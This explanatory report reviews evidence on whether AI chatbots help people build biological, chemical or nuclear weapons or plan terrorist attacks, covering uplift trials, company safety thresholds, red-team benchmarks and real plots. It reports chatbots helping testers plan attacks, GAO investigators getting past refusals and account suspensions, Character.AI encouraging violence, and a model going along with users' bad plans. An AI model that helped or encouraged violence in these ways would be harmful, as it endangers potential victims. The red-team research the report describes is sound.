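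The small number of teams weakens this evidence. If RAND divided the 15 teams evenly among the three conditions, each condition had five, and one team with an unusually good biologist could outweigh the effect of a chatbot.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial with GPT-4. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons*, half of the 100 participants were biologists with doctorates and half were students. OpenAI found "at most a mild uplift" in the accuracy of their answers, too small to be conclusive. It also noted that hazardous biological information is fairly easy to find online without AI.

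Walsh urged policymakers to treat both studies as a starting point for better research, not as definitive. The studies are now mainly of historical interest because today's models are far more capable than the ones tested.

### The trial behind Anthropic's stricter safeguards

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven AI companies and credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report on its models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, describes the trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the web, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans.

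| Group | Average score | Ratio to web only |
|---|---|---|
| Web only | 25 percent, ± 13 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42 percent, ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63 percent, ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more a significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was just under 2.8, but the groups were so small that the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Either extreme is unlikely, since it would require the true averages to lie at opposite ends of the margins in the table. A ratio of 5 was also impossible on these scores, because the web group scored 25 percent and even a perfect score would be only four times that.

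Every participant's plan contained critical failures, including those written with Opus 4. Even so, Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people who have basic scientific training. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes this as a precaution taken while the company was still working out whether the model needed the safeguards. They include stronger protection against theft of the model and filters that check users' questions and the model's answers, at first only for biological weapons.

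A written plan does not show whether its author could carry it out. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory trial in which eight people did basic biology with or without Claude. AI made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people with only the web. The US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory also ran an early hands-on study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), for which OpenAI provided access to ChatGPT. Because such studies were small or short, Anthropic helped sponsor a much larger one.

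### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a trial with 153 people, most of them undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025. It randomly assigned 77 participants to a group with AI and 76 to a group with only the web. Both groups could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

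The five tasks used harmless materials to simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. They had to find a method, pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones, and start again whenever they failed. The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had made them, and the researchers had registered their main measure of success in advance.

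| Measure | With AI | Web only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2 percent (4 of 77) | 6.6 percent (5 of 76) | 0.79 (range 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8 percent | 55.3 percent | 1.25 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7 percent | 62.5 percent | 1.28 |
| Success at a typical task, from a statistical model | – | – | 1.42 (range 0.74 to 2.62) |

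AI made no detectable difference to the main result. Only nine people completed the core tasks, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The range in the first row is a 95 percent confidence interval, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it 2.6-fold.

The evidence that AI helped looks stronger for growing cells. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance among all participants and met it among those who attended regularly. But the second analysis leaves out the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, which partly undoes the random assignment. The researchers also compared several tasks, which raises the odds that at least one would show a difference by chance.

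Hong and colleagues added the analysis in the last row after seeing the results. It pools all five tasks to make up for the small number of successes. In the same analysis, the gain for the whole core sequence was only 1.3-fold, whereas a 1.42-fold gain multiplied across three tasks would be almost threefold, so there is little sign that the gains compounded. Righetti, a senior author of the trial, assumes in his model of a lone attacker that AI coaching would enable eleven times as many people to make a virus. That assumption is about a hypothetical AI with particular capabilities, and the models of mid-2025 fell far short of it.

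AI users did get further before they failed. The researchers divided the four later tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group succeeded at 21 of them. The AI group also finished growing its cells about six days sooner. In a longer trial, more of the AI users might have finished the tasks, or the web group might have caught up.

The trial was too small to detect a moderate effect, mainly because the work proved much harder than predicted. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent with the web and 40 percent with AI, and outside forecasters had expected 12 and 27 percent. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. A new trial would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13 percent.

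The trial also left out much of what an attacker would face. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of supplies, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. The nine people who completed the core tasks therefore did not show that they could do the whole job alone.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, got very different results for work done at a computer. The company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio gave novices eight sets of tasks, from multiple-choice questions to long programming exercises, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the web (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The largest gain on any one set was about fourfold, so the overall figure probably comes from a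 statistical model rather than a simple ratio of average scores.

The sample was small. Ten people without a scientific background did the written tasks over two months, alternating between AI and the web, so each person's results with AI could be compared with their own results without it. Another 47 people, with scientific training and programming experience, mostly did one long task each, either with or without AI.

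The researchers had experts' scores for four of the eight sets, and novices with AI beat the experts, who had only the web, on three of them. But the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes a question, while the novices had ample time. Some novices had also worked on testing AI models, and a few came across questions from two of the sets online. These flaws could have inflated the gain, but they probably don't account for all of it.

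### Why better answers may not mean more success in the laboratory

Both studies used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, so better AI doesn't explain the gap. Chance doesn't easily explain it either, because the laboratory trial's range for a typical task ends at 2.62 and the computer study's begins at 2.63. The two ranges may not be on quite the same scale, though.

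Time probably explains part of why AI helps more with answering questions than with laboratory work. A person with a few hours to answer a question gains a lot from a model that can supply knowledge of the field. In the laboratory, the web group had eight weeks to find the same information. AI users made their first requests for materials sooner than web users, but they asked for the right materials about as often.

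Hands-on skill may also have been the main limit on success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI doubles a novice's chance of finding the right method from 40 to 80 percent, but only one in ten novices who have the right method can carry it out. The success rate then rises from 4 to 8 percent. In a group of 77 people, that is about three successes without AI and six with it. AI would have doubled both the written scores and the laboratory successes, but the increase in laboratory successes would usually be too small to detect in a trial of this size.

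Some of the advice was also wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. They found frequent errors and concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often gave the wrong sequences and supplies for assembling DNA. An expert might have spotted such mistakes, but novices had little way of knowing that a confident answer was false.

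The novices also did not make full use of the models. In the computer study, models alone often outscored the people using them. In the laboratory study, 40 percent of the AI group never sent a model a photograph of their work, and the heaviest users did no better at growing cells than the lightest users. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos can show techniques that are hard to describe. Over the eight weeks, AI users came to see AI as less helpful, while the people without AI grew more confident that it would have helped them.

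### What newer models change

The laboratory trial may understate what a current model can do. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice than those from mid-2025, including on which pieces of DNA to use and how to join them. Nobody has shown that the better advice would have led to more completed work. Novices who assembled the DNA correctly might still have failed to produce the virus, a step where the AI group had no lead even at the halfway mark. But people have had another year to practise using AI, and models can now handle more of the computer work themselves. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

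The trial may overstate the help an attacker would get, because its participants used models without safety filters. A member of the public would have to get past the filters or use an open-weight model, which may be less capable.

Anthropic (2026) describes two newer trials in its April safety report on Mythos Preview. Both tested biologists with doctorates, unlike the Active Site trial, which tested novices. In one of the two, the biologists had 16 hours to write complete instructions for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

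| Help available | Number of attempts | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Participants with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six people who had only the web. Their instructions still wouldn't have worked, though an expert would need less time to repair instructions with four fatal errors than with six. Anthropic had said that fewer than 1.8 fatal errors would concern it, and the best participant had two. The comparison between models is shaky, because people with Opus 4.6 made more errors than people had made with the older Opus 4.5. This may have been due to chance, or because the later group had three days to fit in the work instead of four.

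In the other trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Expert graders found technical gaps in even the best plans. They also noticed that the model tended to elaborate on participants' unworkable ideas when it should have challenged them. More than a dozen outside experts probed the model separately and typically concluded that it would save an expert meaningful time. Several thought it helped most in areas where the user knew least. One cautioned that people may be bad at spotting errors outside their own field, so the model may have helped less than it seemed to.

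Anthropic uses these results to judge each model against two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the higher one if it can help expert teams make a new weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

| Model | Help with known weapons | Help with new weapons |
|---|---|---|
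| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Could not rule it out | Well below the level of concern, under an earlier version of the threshold |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Hard to be confident either way | Below the threshold |
| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Treated as able to help | Below, but a "much less clear" judgement |
| Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Able to help | Below, with some uncertainty |

Anthropic said in June that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. According to the company's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, only people and organisations it has vetted can use Mythos 5.1, while the general public gets the same model with extra filters, under the name Fable 5.1.

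An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably can't replace the experts needed for a new weapon. But it objects that Anthropic relied heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and that no independent body had checked the conclusion. It also says that one automated test may have given the model too small a computing budget to show its full ability, which would have made the model look safer than it is.

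These judgements rest on opinion partly because trials can't keep up with new models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks, says that its models now pass most of the biology tests that are quick to run. This makes it harder to argue that the models are safe, though it doesn't prove that they are dangerous. Laboratory studies might settle the question, but more powerful models come out before the studies finish. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, its results appeared in February 2026, and Mythos Preview came out two months later.

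### Chemical weapons

There is much less evidence on chemical weapons, and it consists mostly of a few experts' opinions. In 2025 Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on the British and American government institutes that test AI. For Mythos Preview, it asked two experts in defence against chemical weapons to explore attacks that would cause more than 3,000 casualties. As in biology, they found that the model was quick at pulling published knowledge together but much weaker at anything new. Mythos 5.1 had three chemical experts, according to the outside review, which is few enough that one person's opinion can change the verdict.

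A different worry is that specialised AI could design toxic molecules. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that an AI model for discovering drugs generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours when used in reverse. To turn one of them into a weapon, an attacker would still have to make it in quantity without being poisoned, keep it stable and release it effectively. Attackers also have little need for new molecules, because known ones are deadly enough.

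Danzig argued from the case of Aum Shinrikyo that a trained chemist can follow a recipe. If so, written advice could matter more in chemistry than in biology, because better recipes and troubleshooting would turn into real ability more directly than they did in the Active Site trial. The lack of comparable chemical trials is therefore a serious gap. Still, AI companies have a good reason for giving biology priority. A chemical agent doesn't spread from person to person, so an attacker who wants more victims has to make and deliver more of it.

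### Radiological and nuclear weapons

Better advice from a chatbot would do little to help anyone build a nuclear weapon, because only large industrial plants can produce the fissile material. States own those plants or watch them closely.

If the material for a weapon is very hard to get, AI help with the technical work adds little, in absolute terms, to the chance of a successful attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting the material and a 50 percent chance of building a working weapon with it. The chance of success is 1 in 20,000. If AI made the technical work certain to succeed, the chance would double to 1 in 10,000. That is one extra success in 20,000 attempts, and very few groups would ever try.

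A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Because this material has legitimate uses, it is more common than the material for a nuclear bomb, which makes a radiological weapon easier to acquire. But owners need licences and have to account for what they hold, and strongly radioactive material is dangerous to handle and can set off detectors. An attack would probably do more harm through fear and cleanup costs than through deaths from radiation. As with other materials, AI might help an attacker deceive a supplier or a guard.

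Since February 2024, Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which evaluates its models for nuclear risks. The agency shares only general findings with the company, and Anthropic doesn't publish the results. This secrecy makes sense, but it means the case for a low nuclear risk depends on how hard it is to get nuclear material, not on any published measurement of AI.

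### Whether the risk is overstated

Sceptics can point out that the most realistic trial found no significant effect. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that developers' tests are not strong evidence that AI can enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They leave out physical obstacles, and outsiders often can't tell exactly what the tests measure. Many scientists also think current safeguards against biological weapons are sufficient, according to MIT Technology Review.

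One reply is that the laboratory trial was too small to be reassuring and that its models were out of date by the time the results came out. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest route to biological harm needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection. The trial gives this argument some support, since more than half of the novices who had only the web to help them managed to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor.

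If novices can teach themselves from videos, however, some of the danger exists without AI, and AI adds less risk. Very few of the novices completed all three core tasks, with or without AI, so basic skills were not enough for everything the trial required.

The case for precaution is that an epidemic could kill so many people that even a small increase in the chance of one could matter more than a large increase in lesser harms. If an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, as in Righetti's model, raising its yearly chance by a tenth of a percentage point adds 2,500 expected deaths a year. Anthropic also says that cheaper equipment and supplies are weakening the material barriers that used to protect people. Epoch AI has doubts about the tests but considers Anthropic's 2025 precautions largely justified, because the tests make the danger plausible.

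Critics can answer that the tenth of a percentage point is a guess, and that a large enough imagined disaster would justify almost any restriction. Anthropic accepts that its filters will sometimes block legitimate science. It limits this by keeping them narrow and exempting researchers it has vetted, so they guard against a possible disaster while doing fairly little harm to research. But the filters do nothing about other developers' open-weight models, and Anthropic has no similar answer to that problem. It concedes that its uncertainty about the risk makes a weak case for asking the whole industry to act.

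## Tests of whether public chatbots help plan attacks

Anthropic's stricter filters covered only biological weapons at first, but most terrorists use guns and bombs. Government testers have also concentrated on other dangers. Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that AI companies' testing agreements with the US government cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He sees no plan to measure systematically how models respond to requests for help with terrorism.

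Three groups outside the AI companies have run such tests since late 2025. All three got help from popular chatbots, but they set very different standards for what counts as help. None measured whether a real attacker would succeed more often with a chatbot than without one.

### The US government's covert tests

The most realistic tests are in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report that GAO, the US Congress's auditor, wrote at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan and released on 18 November. The investigators consulted experts and chose two scenarios, a homemade bomb meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to do economic harm. They used usage statistics to pick the four most popular AI platforms of April 2026 (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and randomly assigned two to each scenario. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*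 (Meyer, 2026) reports that the investigators posed as ordinary users.

Each of the four platforms produced a plan with a method and a specific location in less than 12 hours. All four refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts at some point, but the investigators got round these safeguards every time.

GAO calls the results "feasible", which means its staff could verify that the information was "sufficient to plan and execute an attack". They worked out with experts which parts of the plans they could check safely, then checked those parts through research, surveillance and interviews. They consulted the commander of a big-city bomb squad, among others, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Such checks can reveal a wrong fact or an impossible step, but not whether a particular person would manage to build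 the device without an accident or an arrest.

ABC News reports that the investigators ran each test only once. Four successes in four attempts show that a determined tester can get a plan, but they are weak evidence of how often that happens. If each attempt had only a 50% chance of success, all four would still succeed one time in 16. GAO also cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Its investigators could consult experts, whereas a lone attacker might give up at the first refusal or miss a serious mistake.

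Both grid plans were for physical attacks, not hacking, so the tests provide evidence about local attacks like the one in Moore County but little evidence about a week-long national blackout.

The four companies told GAO that they had taken further steps since the spring and would keep improving their safeguards. According to News Radio 540's *AI Chatbots Generate Terror Plans, GAO Report Finds* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that determined users could get past safeguards, while Google and OpenAI pointed out that the investigators had tested earlier models. That is a reasonable point, since developers replaced several leading models between the tests and the report's release, but the public can't tell whether the newer models would have done better. To prevent misuse of its work, GAO did not disclose the details of the models or which platform had produced which plan, though it shared its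 findings with companies that asked for them.

GAO made no recommendations. Hassan, who plans to hold hearings when the new Congress meets in January, said that if Congress does nothing, it is "a question of when — not if" someone uses AI to plan and carry out a major attack (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks*). The tests support her claim about planning an attack, but not about carrying one out.

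### How chatbots respond to hints of violence

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, worked with CNN to test ten chatbots in November and December 2025. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* lists them as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika, and reports that the testers posed as 13-year-old boys. But Cueto's *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* describes the fake profiles as "including those of minors", which suggests that some of the supposed users were older.

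The testers used 18 scenarios modelled on real kinds of violence in the United States and Europe, including school shootings and political assassinations. They gave the chatbots clues to the user's state of mind, such as racist or misogynist language, so a chatbot could detect that something was wrong even when the question itself looked ordinary.

Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97 percent. My AI and Claude refused more than half the time, and Claude also discouraged the user from violence in 76 percent of its responses. Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases.

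CCDH counted "actionable information" about locations and weapons as help, as Greenberg explains on the technology site Digit. A public map or general facts about a legal weapon could meet this fairly low standard, and the same answer would be harmless for nearly everyone else who asked. But a shop assistant who answers a technical question after a customer has hinted at murder does something wrong, even if the answer is in the catalogue. CCDH's test is best understood as a measure of whether a chatbot stops helping once the user gives cause for alarm, and it is much weaker evidence about whether the chatbot has dangerous knowledge.

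Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* calls the findings eyebrow-raising but apparently limited in scope and statistical rigour. The tests used only 18 scenarios, which supports that caution. If each scenario counts as one observation, a chatbot that helped in half of them could have a true rate of helping anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent. Another round of tests might therefore find that seven or nine chatbots helped more than half the time, instead of eight. But chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between Perplexity, which never refused, and Claude, which usually did.

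### A benchmark for terrorism

Tech Against Terrorism, the London non-profit that Hadley directs, published a test of 27 models in July 2026. It covered four closed models, which people can use only through the developer, and 23 open-weight ones. The researchers listed about 150 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them. They asked each question once, in English, and did not follow up. They gave some questions an openly harmful purpose, some an innocent one and some none.

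Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports that around a third of nearly 2,500 chatbot responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. The models refused outright in 57 percent of responses, and in another 15 percent they began with a refusal but then supplied the content. Since outright refusals give no help, roughly three in four of the responses that weren't outright refusals must have been useful to an attacker.

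News reports also say that three in five models failed the organisation's test. This higher figure comes from a later, larger run of more than 130 models, which CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported in October. It is a share of models, whereas the earlier figure is a share of responses. A model fails if it scores below 90 out of 100 or gives even "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject".

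Under that rule, a model can fail even if it is usually careful. Suppose a model has a one in 200 chance of giving a complete answer to each request about mass-casualty attacks, and testers make 200 such requests. The chance of at least one complete answer is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A strict rule makes sense when one good answer might be enough, but the result doesn't mean that three in five models usually help terrorists.

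The choice of models also affects the July figure. Third parties had altered two of the 27 models to remove their safety training, and those two complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. If every model gave the same number of responses, and everything those two supplied was useful, the share for the other 25 would be about 28 percent instead of a third. Because 23 of the 27 were open-weight, the average is a poor guide to the closed chatbots that GAO tested.

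Open-weight models were not always more compliant, however. Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. The two altered models and two from the French company Mistral ranked lowest. A model can rank well because it refuses to help or because it is unable to, so Hadley wants future tests to score willingness and usefulness separately.

When the researchers kept the technical content of requests the same but replaced a harmful stated purpose with an innocent one, the models' compliance rose from 17 to 42 percent. Developers can't refuse all such requests, because doctors, novelists and police officers have honest reasons to ask about violence. The models also refused about 80 percent of requests concerning explosives but only about a third in some other weapon categories. Hadley thinks developers built their safeguards around the questions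 they expected.

### Comparing the three studies

| | GAO | CCDH and CNN | Tech Against Terrorism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Spring 2026 | November and December 2025 | Published July 2026 |
| Systems | Four most-used platforms | Ten popular chatbots | 27 models, 23 of them open-weight |
| How the testers asked | As ordinary users who kept going after refusals | As users, some of them 13, who hinted at violence | One question each, with a harmful, innocent or unstated purpose |
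| What counts as help | Verified information sufficient to plan and carry out an attack | Actionable information on locations or weapons | Usable help beyond what a web search easily finds |
| Main result | Plans from all four | Eight of ten helped in more than half of responses | About a third of responses helped |

The percentages can't be compared directly because the tests used different standards. A response that CCDH counted as help might offer nothing beyond what a web search would find, and Tech Against Terrorism would not count such a response. It would also fall far short of the complete plan that GAO's investigators sought.

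Claude's results depended on how it was tested. It was among the safest systems in two of the studies, which mostly measured its responses to particular questions. But GAO's investigators, who had hours and kept trying, got a plan from it. A chatbot that refuses most direct requests may therefore deter an impulsive teenager without stopping a patient adult. For more patient users, account suspensions and reports to the police may matter more than refusals.

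The studies also differ in how openly the testers showed their intentions. Tech Against Terrorism's testers sometimes stated a harmful purpose, while CCDH's only implied one. GAO reports that its requests set off safeguards on all four platforms, so at least some of the requests must have looked dangerous. A failure is most troubling when the user has said they want to hurt people, because the request can't have been mistaken for an innocent one.

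All three sets of results predate GPT-6 Astra and the other leading models of autumn 2026. Newer safeguards may block more requests, but the models also contain more knowledge, so a safeguard failure could be more serious than it would have been in the spring. Fewer harmful answers would therefore not by themselves show that the danger had fallen.

### What a web search would have given

The usual objection to such tests is that an attacker could find the same information online. According to the summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the information in its attack plans was not new, but the platforms put it together within hours instead of weeks or months. This time saving appears to be a judgement rather than a measurement. GAO's description of its method includes no second team that planned the same attacks with only a search engine, and press accounts of the CCDH study mention no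 such comparison either.

For each request, Tech Against Terrorism had software run the equivalent web searches, collected what a competent person could have found in a similar time, and graded the difference between that and the model's answer. Hadley reports that 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about explosives or CBRN weapons that went beyond what was publicly available. Nine of them gave accurate content that an attacker could act on.

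This comparison is better evidence of uplift than a count of refusals, but it depends on how well the software searched. A poor search would exaggerate what the models added, while a search better than most people could do would understate how much the models help someone who searches poorly. The number of models that gave "at least one" such answer also rises as testers ask more questions.

The comparison limited the time for searching, which helps reconcile the benchmark with GAO's finding. A short search can miss public facts that take a long time to find. When it does, the chatbot's answer goes beyond the search results without containing anything new, and its value is mostly the time it saves.

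### Whether the plans would work

Hadley describes all of the benchmark's figures as lower bounds because the researchers accepted the first refusal and a real user would not. The figures probably are lower bounds on the models' willingness to help, and GAO's success with persistence supports this. They are not necessarily lower bounds on the danger, because someone with a usable answer would still have much to do to carry out a successful attack.

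In the biology trials, AI improved novices' written answers far more than their laboratory work. A bomb is simpler than a virus, so good advice may bring a novice closer to success. But making a bomb still requires materials and manual work, and a mistake can kill the maker. Shootings and knife attacks require so little knowledge that better information may hardly change the chance of success. For those attacks, AI would matter more if it affected whether someone goes ahead or how well they choose the time and place.

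Researchers could safely measure the effect on planning with a randomised trial like the biology ones. Volunteers would plan something harmless with similar demands, such as an unannounced but lawful event at a busy place. They would not share a terrorist's motives or fears, but the trial would at least show how much of the planning a chatbot improves.

### Speed, tailoring and encouragement

Even if every fact is public, a chatbot may help by saving time. The longer a plot takes, the more chances friends, informants and the police have to notice it, and the more time the plotter has for second thoughts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plotter has a 5 percent chance each week of being caught or giving up, and that planning takes eight weeks and the remaining preparations take four.

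chance of reaching the attack = 0.95^(number of weeks)

Over 12 weeks, the plotter has a 54 percent chance of reaching the attack. If a chatbot cuts the planning to about a day, so that the whole plot takes about four weeks, the chance rises to roughly 81 percent. This is a substantial gain from information that anyone could have found. It would be smaller if practical preparations took up most of the time, or if the plotter's questions alerted the company that runs the chatbot.

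Time may matter even more for people who act on impulse. Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, argues that a user can go from "a vague impulse to a more detailed, actionable plan" within minutes, according to Security Management. The testers had no such impulse, so the study shows how fast the answers came but not whether they would have led anyone to act. Still, if a difficult search would have made some people give up, a quick answer removes that obstacle.

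A chatbot can also fit its advice to the user's town, budget and skills, and revise it when something goes wrong, whereas a web page describes a general case. GAO's investigators got plans for specific places, which a general manual would not have contained. But a tailored plan can contain mistakes, especially if the model goes along with the user's bad ideas, as Mythos Preview tended to do with Anthropic's biologists. Such agreement might make an attacker more confident but the attack more likely to fail.

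Encouragement is the hardest of these effects to measure. Hadley argues that the search-engine objection wrongly rests on the idea that a single piece of information turns a harmless person into a capable attacker. He says a model can also correct a misunderstanding, overcome a hesitation or make a lonely person feel that someone takes the project seriously. Over a long conversation, he argues, "small nudges compound". His benchmark could not test this claim because it allowed only one question at a time.

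The argument is plausible because it concerns intent, and a lack of intent keeps most people from violence. It differs from the case for restricting technical information, since a chatbot could encourage someone without revealing any dangerous facts. The seven cases in which Character.AI encouraged violence show that this can happen, at least in conversations with testers.

Chatbots can also discourage violence. A search engine can return a page about explosives without comment, whereas Claude tried to talk most of CCDH's supposed attackers out of violence and often offered details of crisis helplines. If such replies work even occasionally, chatbots could prevent some attacks while helping with others. Nobody can estimate from these three studies whether chatbots prevent more attacks than they assist, because everyone asking for help was a tester with no intention of hurting anyone.

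## Recorded use of AI by terrorists and violent plotters

Evidence of how people planning real violence have used AI comes from police statements, criminal charges, lawsuits and interviews. Courts have tested few of these claims, and hardly any of the cases show whether the plot would have gone differently without AI. In the best-known cases, the plotters used AI to prepare familiar kinds of attack with knives, guns and homemade bombs.

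### How many plots involve a chatbot

Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI helped with the practical side of terrorism or mass violence, according to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention congress. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths, though AI didn't necessarily cause those deaths. If a gunman asked a chatbot one question and then killed eight people, all eight deaths would presumably count.

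The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, chose its cases more narrowly. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026, analyses twelve violent plots that chatbots supported. It excludes propaganda and covers only plots in which generative AI helped to prepare violence. It concentrates on Europe and North America, where ICCT has found at least eleven such plots since the beginning of 2025. A dataset like this can show how plotters use AI but not whether they succeed more often than other plotters, because it includes no plots without AI.

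Known plots involving chatbots are still a small minority. *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026), the yearly terrorism report from the EU police agency Europol, counts 45 attacks and 486 arrests for terrorist offences in the EU in 2025. ICCT's eleven plots cover two continents and almost two years. The figures count different things, and police may often not know that a suspect used a chatbot, but the gap is large. Europol also reports that lone attackers or small groups were behind most attacks and plots. They have few experts to ask, so a chatbot could make more difference to them than to a large organisation.

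The number of such cases seems to be growing. Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, found a "notable rise" that year in cases where extremists used AI to plan or prepare attacks. Plotters in their database used AI to learn about subjects such as explosives and avoiding detection, make pictures of the planned attack, and refine their tactics in conversation with it.

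Some of this rise would have happened even if AI made nobody more dangerous. As a larger share of the population uses chatbots, a larger share of plotters probably will too. Police have also started to look for chatbot records. A rise in the total number of attacks, or in the share that succeed, would be better evidence of harm than a rise in the number of plotters who use chatbots.

### What is proved and what is alleged

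In the firmest case, a chatbot encouraged a plotter rather than giving him instructions. On Christmas Day 2021, police at Windsor Castle arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow. He had told a chatbot called Sarai, which he treated as his girlfriend, that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He later pleaded guilty to an offence under Britain's Treason Act. The conversations, which took place almost a year before ChatGPT came out, are not in doubt, but nobody can know whether he would have gone to the castle without them.

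In the Las Vegas case, the evidence that the attacker used AI is also strong. A Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside a hotel there in January 2025, and the attacker was the only person who died. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that investigation logs showed him using ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives and on evading the police. But he was a serving soldier in the US Army's special forces, far from a novice, and OpenAI said that the chatbot had given him only public information. The case therefore provides very little evidence about whether AI makes attackers more capable.

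The car explosion near New Delhi's historic Red Fort in November 2025 was much deadlier, but the evidence of AI use is weaker. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports that Tech Against Terrorism concluded that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand. According to CSIS, a May 2026 charge sheet from India's National Investigation Agency alleges that the main accused used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket.

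The charge sheet is an accusation, and even if it is true, the passage that CSIS quotes doesn't tie the chatbot to the fatal bomb, because the passage is about a rocket and the bomb was in a car. The accused also had YouTube, which the novices in the Active Site laboratory trial rated their most helpful resource. A court would have to separate what he learned from each source before anyone could say how much ChatGPT had added.

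Several of the other suspects were teenagers. In May 2025 a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, stabbed three girls at his school. *Beyond Misuse*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, says he allegedly sent a newspaper a manifesto written with ChatGPT's help. ASIS International cites an analysis that says he spent months using a chatbot to refine the manifesto and his plan. The plot's slowness counts against the idea that chatbots are dangerous mainly because they are fast, and it meant that for months there was a record someone might have noticed.

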